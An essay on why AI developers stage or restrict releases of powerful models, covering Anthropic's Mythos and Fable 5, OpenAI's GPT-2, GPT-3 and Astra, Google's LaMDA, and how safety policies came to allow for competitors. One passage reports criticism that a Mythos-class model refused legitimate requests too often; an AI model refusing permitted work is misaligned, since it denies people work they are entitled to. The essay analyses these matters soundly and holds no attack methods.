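# Commercial incentives and the staged or restricted release of frontier AI capabilities

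## What it means to hold back an AI capability

Companies that develop advanced AI models sometimes hold back part of what those models can do. A developer may release a model in steps, sell it only to customers it has vetted, block requests on certain subjects, or keep the model for its own staff. Developers usually do this because the capability is dangerous. A model that writes excellent software can also write software for breaking into computers, and a model that helps a biologist can help someone who wants to make a weapon. But the developer has also spent money on the model and has rivals, so it is under pressure to sell. How long a company will hold back a dangerous capability under that pressure, and what it gives up by doing so, became practical questions in 2026.

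On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to put on general sale. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced a scheme to use the model for defence, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in a system known for its security, was 27 years old. Anthropic gave access to eleven outside launch partners, among them Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

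Sixty-three days later, on 9 June, Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5 to everyone. Fable 5 was a successor to the April model, and Anthropic counted both as "Mythos-class", its name for models at or above the level of Mythos Preview. Anthropic said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that new filters had made the sale safe. Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* that Anthropic had gone in less than three months from judging that no existing safeguards were sufficient to releasing a public version.

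Anthropic had written in April that its eventual goal was to let customers use Mythos-class models at scale once it had better safeguards, so that may be less of a reversal than it sounds. The dates are equally consistent with Anthropic having finished its safety work in two months and with it having been unwilling to leave its best product unsold any longer. Deciding which explanation is right, or how much each contributed, requires being precise about what Anthropic withheld and from whom.

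### Four ways of holding back

*General release* means selling a model, or offering it for free, to anyone who accepts the ordinary terms. Developers can stop short of general release in four main ways, and they often combine several.

The simplest way to hold back a capability is to delay the whole model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in a forthcoming model called Astra. Critical is a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's policy, a model meets this threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a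 general goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it concluded that the model did meet the threshold and that its safeguards were now good enough for release. General release followed on 3 September (*Safety overview*, 2026). The length of the delay depends on when OpenAI would otherwise have launched Astra, so the 27 days between the warning and the release do not measure it.

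A developer can instead limit who may use the model, which is called *restricted release*. Mythos Preview is the clearest case, since only approved organisations had access to it. The developer can later widen access, as Anthropic did when it added about 150 organisations to the first 50 or so (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2 June 2026). A *staged release* proceeds in planned steps, to more users or with more capability each time. Under a *trusted-access programme*, vetted users get a model with some safeguards relaxed. For example, when Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned a programme for biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones.

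The third way is to sell the model to everyone and block some subjects. A *safeguard* is any measure that stops or detects misuse of a model in use. The most important safeguard here is the *classifier*, a separate AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those in a forbidden area. Fable 5 launched with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model. When a classifier flags a request or answer, the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, instead of being refused, and the customer sees a notice of the change. This is called a *fallback*. Classifiers also flag some harmless requests, which are called *false positives*.

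Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. That figure is an average over all customers, so it is a poor guide to how often the filter affected any one profession. At launch, most requests about biology and chemistry went to the older model, so a molecular biologist would have run into the filter constantly, while a company writing accounting software would hardly have noticed it.

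Finally, a developer can keep a model in-house. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a model it called only "Model 2". Its staff were using it heavily for coding and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), and the company had no plans to sell it. It is unclear whether this counts as restraint. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), thought that Model 2 might be specialised for internal tasks, too dangerous to sell, or withheld for fear of speeding up others. A developer can still benefit from a model it keeps from customers. Anthropic's own staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February, six weeks before its official announcement.

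All four methods require the developer to keep the model on computers it controls. Customers reach it through a website or an API, an interface that lets their software send requests to the developer's servers. With an *open-weight model*, anyone can download the parameters, the numbers that make the model work. Toh and Jain (2026) write in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that the developer can then no longer monitor use, cut off an abuser, update a safeguard or withdraw the model, at least for copies already downloaded. Safety training also offers little protection once the parameters are public. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid it in a large open-weight model from Meta for under $200 of computing.

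Capabilities can also leak more slowly, even from closed models, through *distillation*. This means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. Anthropic says it worries that a copy could reach the public without the original's safeguards. A copy would also compete with the original, so the classifier against distillation protects Anthropic's sales as well as public safety.

### The model and the capability

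Toh and Jain complain that arguments about release confuse the decision about how capable a system may become with the decision about who may obtain a given capability. The events of April and June 2026 make a further distinction necessary, between withholding a model and withholding a capability.

In April Anthropic withheld an entire model, Mythos Preview, so firms outside the partner list could not use it even for harmless tasks such as tidying a spreadsheet. In June it withheld only a capability. Anyone could buy Fable 5 for spreadsheets, law or ordinary programming, but classifiers kept the general public from using its hacking skill. Vetted security organisations could use that skill through Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. General customers therefore waited 63 days for a model of this class, and its hacking ability was still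 restricted when that wait ended.

Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview suggests that it is difficult to build a model without the dangerous skill, because the model's hacking ability came from its general strength in coding and reasoning, which is what most customers are paying for. The company therefore has to block the skill from outside the model by inspecting requests, which are often ambiguous. Finding vulnerabilities is *dual-use*, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful ends. A request to look for security holes in a program reads the same whether it comes from the program's maintainer or an attacker. Developers hope to deny attackers *uplift*, the help a model gives them beyond what other sources already give, so an explanation that anyone can find with a search engine doesn't count.

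Withholding the whole model is hard for an outsider to get around, but it also turns away every harmless customer. A filter lets those customers in, but it has to be accurate. If it is too strict, it blocks harmless requests. If it is too loose, or if somebody finds a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards, the company is in effect selling the dangerous capability. Anthropic considers it probably impossible to prevent every general-purpose jailbreak, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

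### Why a developer wants to sell

The developer has to rent or buy many thousands of specialised chips and run them for weeks or months before it has a model to sell. Money already spent is not in itself a reason to do anything, but a company that never recovers it cannot pay for the next model, and the bills for that model arrive early. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), which goes through the company's share prospectus, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. The company had about $131 billion in hand and third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, so the commitments equalled about twelve years of revenue at that quarter's rate. Anthropic was in no danger of running out of cash in October 2026, but it could meet these commitments only by growing very fast.

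Each answer also costs the developer something, because producing it occupies chips. Developers therefore charge by the *token*, a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word. Fable 5 launched at $10 per million tokens that a customer sends and $50 per million that the model returns. If a developer doesn't sell a model, it can use those chips for other products or for research. When chips are scarce, holding a model back therefore costs less than the list price suggests.

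Developers can also limit access to a model because of scarce capacity rather than danger. Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in its subscription plans only until 22 June and to charge separately for it after that, because it was unsure it could meet demand. Outsiders therefore cannot assume that a developer is rationing a new model for safety reasons.

Delay puts more pressure on a developer than either cost. A developer can charge a high price for the best model only while it is the best, and rivals catch up. In early June, Anthropic warned that competitors might release similar models within six to twelve months, Leodex reported in *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to 150 orgs ahead of IPO filing*. A 63-day wait uses up about a third of a six-month lead, or a sixth of a twelve-month one. Customers seem to notice which developer is ahead. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third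 quarter, which Mowshowitz considered disappointing and attributed partly to Anthropic's models having slipped in practical quality relative to OpenAI's and others'. This is one commentator's reading of a single quarter, and he also mentions customers' dislike of Fable's data-retention rules and a possible seasonal dip.

Filters reduce the loss from waiting but don't remove it. By September, one of the main criticisms of Anthropic's first Mythos-class releases was that the model was "too keen to refuse legitimate requests", according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The company's updated versions intervened 85% less often on medical and biological questions.

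### Why a developer may want to wait

The first reason developers give for holding back a capability is misuse. In its prospectus, Anthropic names malware, phishing and attacks on infrastructure, and warns that misuse in biology could do even greater harm (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Most of that harm would fall on strangers, so one might expect a profit-seeking company to give it too little weight.

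Some of the losses would fall on the developer, however. Anthropic told investors that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole insurance industry, could cover the losses from a catastrophic AI incident. Shareholders would bear any uninsured losses. Damage to the developer's reputation could also reduce sales. Anthropic warned that its public quarrel with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, and a hospital or bank could plausibly react at least as strongly to news that Claude had helped someone break into one. Lawyers write the risk section of a prospectus largely to protect the company from later lawsuits, so these passages are better evidence that the risks exist than that companies set release dates because of them.

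The reason most specific to hacking is that delay gives defenders time. Someone has to find a flaw, report it and write a fix, and attackers can use the flaw until users install that fix. If defenders get a powerful model first, they can fix flaws before attackers have an equally good tool for finding them. By 2 June, Anthropic's partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws, though finding a flaw is only the first step. The software developer Simon Willison, who could not use the model because he was not among the partners, called the extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off".

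This benefit lasts only as long as the commercial lead. Anthropic expected such capabilities to spread soon, possibly to actors not committed to using them safely. Once another developer sells an equally capable model without filters, continued restraint protects far fewer people, and the company holding back keeps losing sales. If a rival is six months behind, the company therefore has reason to give defenders the model immediately and not to withhold it from paying customers for very long.

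Delaying a release does not necessarily hurt a company commercially. In April, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Fortune (2026) observed that declaring a model too powerful to release was an unusual stance for such a company but "could pay off in the long run". After up to $100 million in credits, partners had to pay for Mythos Preview at two and a half times the price Anthropic later set for Fable 5.

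Anthropic's legal form permits it to delay a release at a financial loss but does not specify how long the delay should last. It is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that it must balance stockholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. According to a footnote in the *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the decision in April against general release did not stem from the requirements of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the document in which the company sets its own capability thresholds.

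## 2019 to 2022: GPT-2 in stages, then access through an API

OpenAI made the best-known early attempt to hold back a language model. On 14 February 2019, it announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications*. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, were among the co-authors. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The model could continue a few opening lines coherently for a page or more, though it usually took a few tries to get a good passage.

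OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. AI researchers normally published these so that others could check their results and build on them. OpenAI hoped to limit how many organisations would reproduce GPT-2 at first and to give researchers time to discuss the consequences, though it did not expect to stop a capable group from reproducing the model.

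OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages partly for reasons other than danger. Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers, quotes a senior OpenAI employee who called the decision partly "a symbolic thing". Staff expected much more capable models within a few years and wanted researchers to have practised caution by then. They had also noticed a Google post about a related system that mentioned generating long, realistic articles, and they wanted to frame the discussion before Google did.

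### The four releases

In its February announcement, OpenAI did not promise that it would ever release the full model. In May it adopted a staged release plan, and over the next six months it published the remaining versions of the model.

| Date (2019) | Parameters | Share of full model | Credibility score given by readers, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% | not reported |
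| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| 20 August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% | 6.91 |

(OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

Before the May release, OpenAI considered how easily different kinds of users could get coherent text out of each model, how much human help that took, and how soon others were likely to publish an equivalent model. It also looked for signs of misuse and weighed the demand from legitimate users. Meanwhile, it gave outside partners the larger models to study. In August, OpenAI still reserved the right to change its plan if a partner found something alarming or people misused the 774-million-parameter model.

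Researchers at Cornell University tested whether readers believed the text. In one group, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the New York Times. A person had selected some of the samples, as a propagandist would, so the 72% figure does not describe raw output. OpenAI wrote in August that such results made it more cautious about releasing models. By November it was less cautious, concluding from the scores in the table that releasing the full model added little risk because readers found it only slightly more credible than the one already public. That is reasonable for the last step alone, but the larger increase in credibility had already come in August, and a developer that compares each model only with the previous one can make a large total change without any single step looking large.

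OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company had estimated that a working system would need an accuracy of at least 99.9%. A detector that misclassified 5% of human writing would flag 50,000 of every million genuine posts. Partners at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain the published models to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

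Yet OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found people discussing GPT-2 as a tool for spam and phishing, but no sign that they had built anything. This is fairly weak evidence that the full model was safe to publish. People ran the smaller models on their own computers, where OpenAI could not monitor them, and for most of the nine-month staged release the public had no full-size model to misuse.

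Clark (2024) judged in *Import AI 375* that all the harms OpenAI had listed did happen later, but mostly with systems far better than GPT-2 and after companies had built very simple interfaces to them. He thought the most disruptive use was probably producing low-grade text to make money online, which OpenAI had not listed.

### Copies, and the charge of publicity

GPT-2 was not very hard to copy. OpenAI had described its methods, the training text came from the public web, and the computing cost tens of thousands of dollars. In late May a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI announced Grover, a similar model trained specifically to write fake news. Like OpenAI, they kept the largest version off the internet at first, but they sent it to researchers who asked by email. Grover's lead author, Rowan Zellers, told Shevlane that withholding such models was the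 biggest danger, because researchers needed to study them to find defences.

In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he had trained a model the size of the full GPT-2. It had taken him about 200 hours on computers that Google lent him for free. He planned to publish it on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. Clark, then head of policy at OpenAI, described the possible misuses to him in more detail, but Leahy was still inclined to publish. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, argued that GPT-2 itself would do little harm, but that a habit of waiting would matter a great deal once models became dangerous. Leahy changed his mind at once and kept the model private. He conceded in an *Addendum* that releasing his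 model would have had less impact than releasing OpenAI's.

OpenAI could not expect to have such a conversation with everyone. On 20 August it observed that nobody had yet published a full-size model. Two days later, two master's students at Brown University published one. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google again provided. It also noted that the students had no previous experience with language modelling. In September the software company Salesforce published a slightly larger model of its own.

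Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success. He estimates that four to seven months passed before a malicious actor could have downloaded a model comparable to the full GPT-2. Several groups also held back their larger models while OpenAI held back its own. OpenAI said the November release completed its plan and would help people working on detection. An employee admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had also contributed to the decision.

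Clark suspects that the delay provoked some of the copying, and that fewer people would have wanted to "prove us wrong" if OpenAI had simply published GPT-2. Leahy similarly told Shevlane that the mystery around the model had made it more exciting to reproduce. In any case, the cost barrier did not last. Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), estimates that training a model to GPT-2's level cost about $43,000 in 2019 and about $73 by January 2026.

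Many researchers thought OpenAI was seeking attention. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reports that some dismissed the decision as a publicity stunt. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, applauded the gradual approach but questioned "all the fanfare". Shevlane notes that a developer cannot call a new model dangerously capable without also claiming a breakthrough. University researchers already felt that company labs got too much credit, so they took the warning as a boast.

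Clark replied for OpenAI that AI developers would one day need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and had to create them because none existed. This does not really answer the charge, since an experiment can still be good publicity. But the simplest commercial motive was absent, because OpenAI was not selling GPT-2 and gave away each version it released. It lost some goodwill through the delay, but no sales.

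### Selling access to GPT-3

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI's researchers put the paper online in May 2020 without a company announcement, and one employee told Shevlane that they had deliberately made it dull. In June OpenAI began offering access to the model through an API, the company's first commercial product.

The API had started that January as an internal tool that let more staff experiment with large models. According to the same employee, people then realised it might be good enough to sell. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI the year before, and OpenAI had "a slight incentive to try and make some money".

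Every request to the API passes through OpenAI's servers, so the company can count requests and charge for them. It can also scan inputs and outputs, review an application before its developer launches it, and cut off a customer who breaks the rules. GPT-2 had come with a licence that asked people to use it "responsibly", but the licence did not define the word, and OpenAI had little means of enforcing responsible use.

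Hosted access let OpenAI block a particular use without withholding the model from everyone, and change its rules as it learned what customers were doing. It also eased the dispute with academics, who could now study the model without OpenAI having to trust them with a copy, though they could see only what the interface showed them. This suited most customers well enough because GPT-3 was too large for them to run themselves. Leahy estimated that the necessary hardware would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

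At first, customers had to join a waiting list. OpenAI removed the list in November 2021, about seventeen months after the API launched, and said that progress on safety had made wider access possible. Developers in supported countries could then sign up and start immediately. This was a much smaller commitment than publishing GPT-2 had been, because OpenAI could still revoke any customer's access.

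The controls depended on people being unable to download an equivalent model elsewhere, and for some time they could not. Leahy, who had come to think that researchers needed open access to GPT-3 to understand its successors, helped lead EleutherAI, a volunteer group that tried to reproduce the model. Google's free computing was no longer enough, and a chip shortage delayed the machines a cloud company had ordered for the project. By February 2022, about two years after OpenAI trained GPT-3, the group's largest model was about a ninth the size of GPT-3. Shevlane calls this barrier a "compute moat", and the OpenAI employee who spoke to him had expected it to last "a year, at best".

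Two other companies, Cohere in Canada and AI21 Labs in Israel, trained comparable models and also sold access through an API, under rules much like OpenAI's. Shevlane found that AI21's terms of use often hyperlinked the company's own name to OpenAI's charter.

### Structured access and the gradient of release

Shevlane calls providing capabilities through a controlled interface of this kind *structured access*, as Toh and Jain note. In Shevlane's analysis of GPT-3, the method prevents misuse under two conditions. No copy of the model can be freely available, since anyone with bad intentions would use that instead, and the developer must screen what passes through its interface. Other companies can offer equivalent models, but all of them must impose robust controls too, because one permissive seller can undermine the others' controls.

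Irene Solaiman, who had worked on the GPT-2 release at OpenAI, described structured access as one of several release options in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The options range from a fully closed model through staged release, hosted access, API access and downloadable parameters to a fully open system. A developer gives up some control with each step towards openness, and may end up more open than it intended. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on hosted servers before publishing the parameters, but the parameters leaked after 12 days.

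API access lies between the two ends of this gradient and lets a developer charge for every request. A developer that keeps a model entirely closed earns nothing from customers, and if it publishes the parameters, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without paying. OpenAI received mostly criticism for keeping GPT-2's parameters private in 2019, but from 2020 keeping parameters private protected its income. Shevlane writes that the ability to tackle misuse "goes hand-in-hand with the commercialisation of the model". He does not claim that OpenAI planned this, and allows that the API may have been mainly a business strategy with safety as a bonus.

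Keeping the parameters private is the only measure that serves both aims. A developer that charges per request loses revenue whenever it turns a customer away or forbids a profitable use, and OpenAI both bore this loss and decided how strict to be. Bommasani and colleagues, in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), suggested that a neutral "staged release board" could choose who gets early access to a model. One benefit would be to protect outside auditors who feared that a developer would deny them access for publishing unflattering results.

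Selling access to GPT-3 also drew the public attention that its researchers had wanted to avoid. Interest jumped in July 2020, nearly two months after the paper came out, when early customers began posting demonstrations of the model writing working software. Some people concerned about AI risk thought this attention would speed up the development of more dangerous systems. Late that year, a group of safety researchers left OpenAI to start the company that became Anthropic. Shevlane reports that onlookers often cited the API as the reason, though those who left had not publicly criticised OpenAI by the time he wrote.

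## 2022 to early 2026: competition for customers and written promises to hold back

Until late 2022, a company could keep a good chatbot to itself and lose few customers, because nobody else was offering one to the public. OpenAI changed that on 30 November 2022, when it released ChatGPT free on the web. Fortune (2023) reported that ChatGPT's popularity set off a "code red" at Google, whose search business it threatened. In January 2023, Microsoft invested another $10 billion in OpenAI.

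ChatGPT gave other developers more to lose by waiting and made releasing less risky. TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot* argued that Google could now lose the market if it delayed long enough. It added that ChatGPT would draw criticism that would otherwise have fallen on Google, and would make people sceptical of what chatbots told them.

### LaMDA, the first Claude and GPT-4

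Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each had an unreleased language model when ChatGPT appeared. Google had announced its model, LaMDA, in May 2021. Two Google researchers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, wanted to build their chatbot into the company's voice assistant. Executives refused, saying it did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness, according to TipRanks's summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

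The same report described a commercial motive, which was that executives feared for Google's reputation and its search advertising business, which Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened* put at more than $200 billion. Google earns money when people click through search results, and a chatbot that answers the question gives them less reason to click. So before ChatGPT, Google's commercial interest and its stated safety concerns both favoured keeping the model private, and outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

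In December 2022, Google employees asked at a company meeting whether Google had missed its chance. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, replied that the company had to move "conservatively" because of its size and the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. They worried that the system would give convincing but wrong answers. By the end of January, Google had told one of its AI teams in an internal memo to prioritize a response to ChatGPT (Fortune (2023)). On 6 February, Pichai announced a test version of Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA. Google opened it to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March.

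Google does not seem to have solved the problem of wrong answers in those three months. According to a Bloomberg investigation described in Tech.co's *Google Reportedly Overruled a Risk Assessment to Launch Bard AI*, employees who tried Bard called it a liar, and one warned that its advice on landing a plane and on scuba diving could hurt people. Google reportedly overruled a risk assessment that March. These are second-hand accounts from insiders, but they are consistent with the dates, and competition is the only thing known to have changed between December and March.

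Anthropic trained its first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. It later explained in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it had used the model for safety research instead of releasing it, because it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It began to offer Claude once the gap between the model and the best public systems had narrowed, largely because of ChatGPT. This was consistent with its reason for waiting, since releasing a model no better than what people can already use does little to speed up progress. But it also meant that competitors largely determined how long Anthropic waited.

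OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and announced it on 14 March 2023, the day Anthropic launched Claude. OpenAI spent the months in between training the model to refuse harmful requests and having outside experts attack it. Of the three delays, this one comes closest to having ended because the developer finished the work it gave as its reason for waiting. Even so, OpenAI wrote in the model's system card that forecasters it consulted expected a further six-month delay to reduce the risk of a race between developers, and it released the model without that delay. Microsoft had already been running a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine since early February.

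| Model | Delay before public release | Reason given for waiting | What ended the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | About 22 months from announcement | Safety, fairness, wrong answers, reputation | ChatGPT's success |
| First Claude | About a year from training | Avoiding faster progress in AI | Public systems had nearly caught up |
| GPT-4 | About 7 months from training | Testing and safety training | OpenAI judged the work sufficient |

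None of the three companies had published what it would need to establish before releasing its model, so each could decide it had waited long enough and release the model without breaking a promise.

### What the policies required

Anthropic made such a promise in September 2023, in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023). The policy defined "AI Safety Levels", modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. A model reached the third level, ASL-3, if access to it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself without human help. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

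Before deploying an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to have leading experts spend at least many dozens of hours in each subject trying to get dangerous help from it, and could deploy the model only if they failed. It also had to run automated systems to detect misuse. If its models advanced faster than its safety measures, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford such a pause.

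OpenAI followed in December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), under which it rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the ability to act autonomously. The rule for release was "Only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed". "Post-mitigation" means after OpenAI has applied its safeguards, so a model with a dangerous underlying ability could still go on sale if the safeguards lowered its rating to medium or below.

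In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced this scale with two thresholds, High and Critical. A model with a High capability needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" before release. To show this, OpenAI can argue that the model resists attempts to misuse it, that monitoring would catch an abuser in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. A Critical model needs safeguards even during development, and OpenAI promised to halt work on such a model until it had specified those safeguards. It had to apply this rule to Astra in 2026. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework, saying that it did not fit the definition of severe harm. Fake news and other persuasive text had been among its main reasons for holding back GPT-2.

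Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published its first framework in May 2024 and has revised it three times, most recently in April 2026, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The framework uses "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra measures. In the tentative first version, Google DeepMind said it was "piloting" the approach and promised mainly to test for these levels and prepare plans in advance. The later requirement is firmer. Staff must write a safety case, an argument that they have reduced severe risks to an acceptable level, and it must receive "affirmative approval from an appropriate corporate governance body" before general release, in the words of ConductAtlas, which summarises company policies.

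The policies spread quickly. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have one, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and its predecessor, ARC Evals, helped Anthropic write the first such policy.

The three companies promised to delay a release until safeguards were ready, but none promised to keep a dangerous model off the market indefinitely. From the beginning, Anthropic had planned ways to keep selling. Version 1.0 of its policy allowed it to give potentially harmful biology capabilities to a small group of vetted researchers. By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had added interim measures for a model whose full safeguards were late, such as blocking some answers or passing requests in one subject to a weaker model. Where several measures were equally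 safe, Anthropic would choose the one that changed least for customers. It wrote that withdrawing a model altogether should "rarely be necessary".

All three companies also decide for themselves whether they have met their conditions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer made that decision and had to inform the board. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can act without the group. OpenAI's board can reverse that decision.

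### Clauses about competitors

A written promise to wait puts a company at a greater disadvantage if a competitor has made no such promise. Anthropic considered this in 2023 and at first refused to allow for it. In a footnote to version 1.0, it accepted that a model might later need weaker protections if defences improved or dangerous information became easier to find. But that calculation "should not include the effects of other companies' language models", because counting them could start a race to the bottom. The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, Anthropic would consult governments and explain its decision publicly as far as it could.

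Thirteen months later, Anthropic reversed this position, again in a footnote. In version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in October 2024, Anthropic wrote that "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. The reason was that Anthropic's own contribution to the danger would then be small. If it lowered the safeguards, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. The document's change log, which describes what Anthropic considered the most notable changes, does not include this one.

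OpenAI's clause of April 2025 attracted much more attention, though it came six months later and is in some ways stricter. It applies once a competitor has developed or released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI must be able to "rigorously confirm" this. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements in that area if it meets three conditions:

- It judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
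- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to support that claim.

A competitor's behaviour can also affect OpenAI's decisions without this clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary release, it considers, among other factors, the risk that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI made no commitment to acknowledge this step publicly. A careless release by another company could therefore make weaker safeguards look sufficient before OpenAI formally lowered the requirement.

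In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy around the problem. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry ought to do. It hopes to meet the industry recommendations, but "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix sets out when it will still delay a model because of safety:

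| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, has strong safety measures | Delay until it matches or exceeds them |
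| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table omits the situation that worries Anthropic most, in which a careless competitor is close behind, and Anthropic has made no commitment to delay in that case. Using the table also requires evidence about other companies' unreleased models, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack enough information to know which situation it is in.

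The commitment changed more than any single clause suggests. Under version 1.0, Anthropic had to delay unless there was an emergency. Under version 2.0, it had to delay unless it cited a competitor's behaviour and changed the requirement. For the most capable models, version 3.0 requires a delay only if Anthropic can establish that its competitors are far behind or behaving responsibly, so uncertainty about them, which used to be a reason to keep waiting, now releases the company from the commitment.

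### Would stopping alone help?

Anthropic justified the rewrite by arguing that risk depends on what all developers do. If one paused while the others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) added three practical difficulties. First, tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, especially in biology, so a company that stopped would struggle to persuade others to join it. Second, governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, one company might be unable to provide some of the protections Anthropic had envisaged for later models. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged security against the most capable state attackers to be "currently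 not possible".

Google's experience with LaMDA gives this argument some support. Google's restraint delayed its own chatbot but did not keep chatbots from the public, and it let OpenAI decide how people first encountered them. The episode also supports the critics, because Google went from caution to a hurried launch within about three months of a competitor's release, and each company that gives way like this gives the next one a reason to do the same.

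Fortune (2025) reported that critics of OpenAI's revision focused on its statement that it "may adjust our requirements" if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. On its own, that sentence sounds more permissive than the clause it describes. Two companies that both followed OpenAI's rule could not keep weakening their safeguards in response to each other, since each would have to stay more protective than the other. But one careless developer could give every other company room to weaken its safeguards, and a company would meet the third condition by being only slightly more protective than that developer.

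The condition about overall risk is also weaker than it looks, because it encourages each company to consider only the risk it adds. If five developers each reason that their own release adds little risk given the other four, all five may release, and the total increase in risk can still be large. OpenAI reasoned similarly in 2019, when it justified releasing the full GPT-2 by comparing it with the half-size version it had already published.

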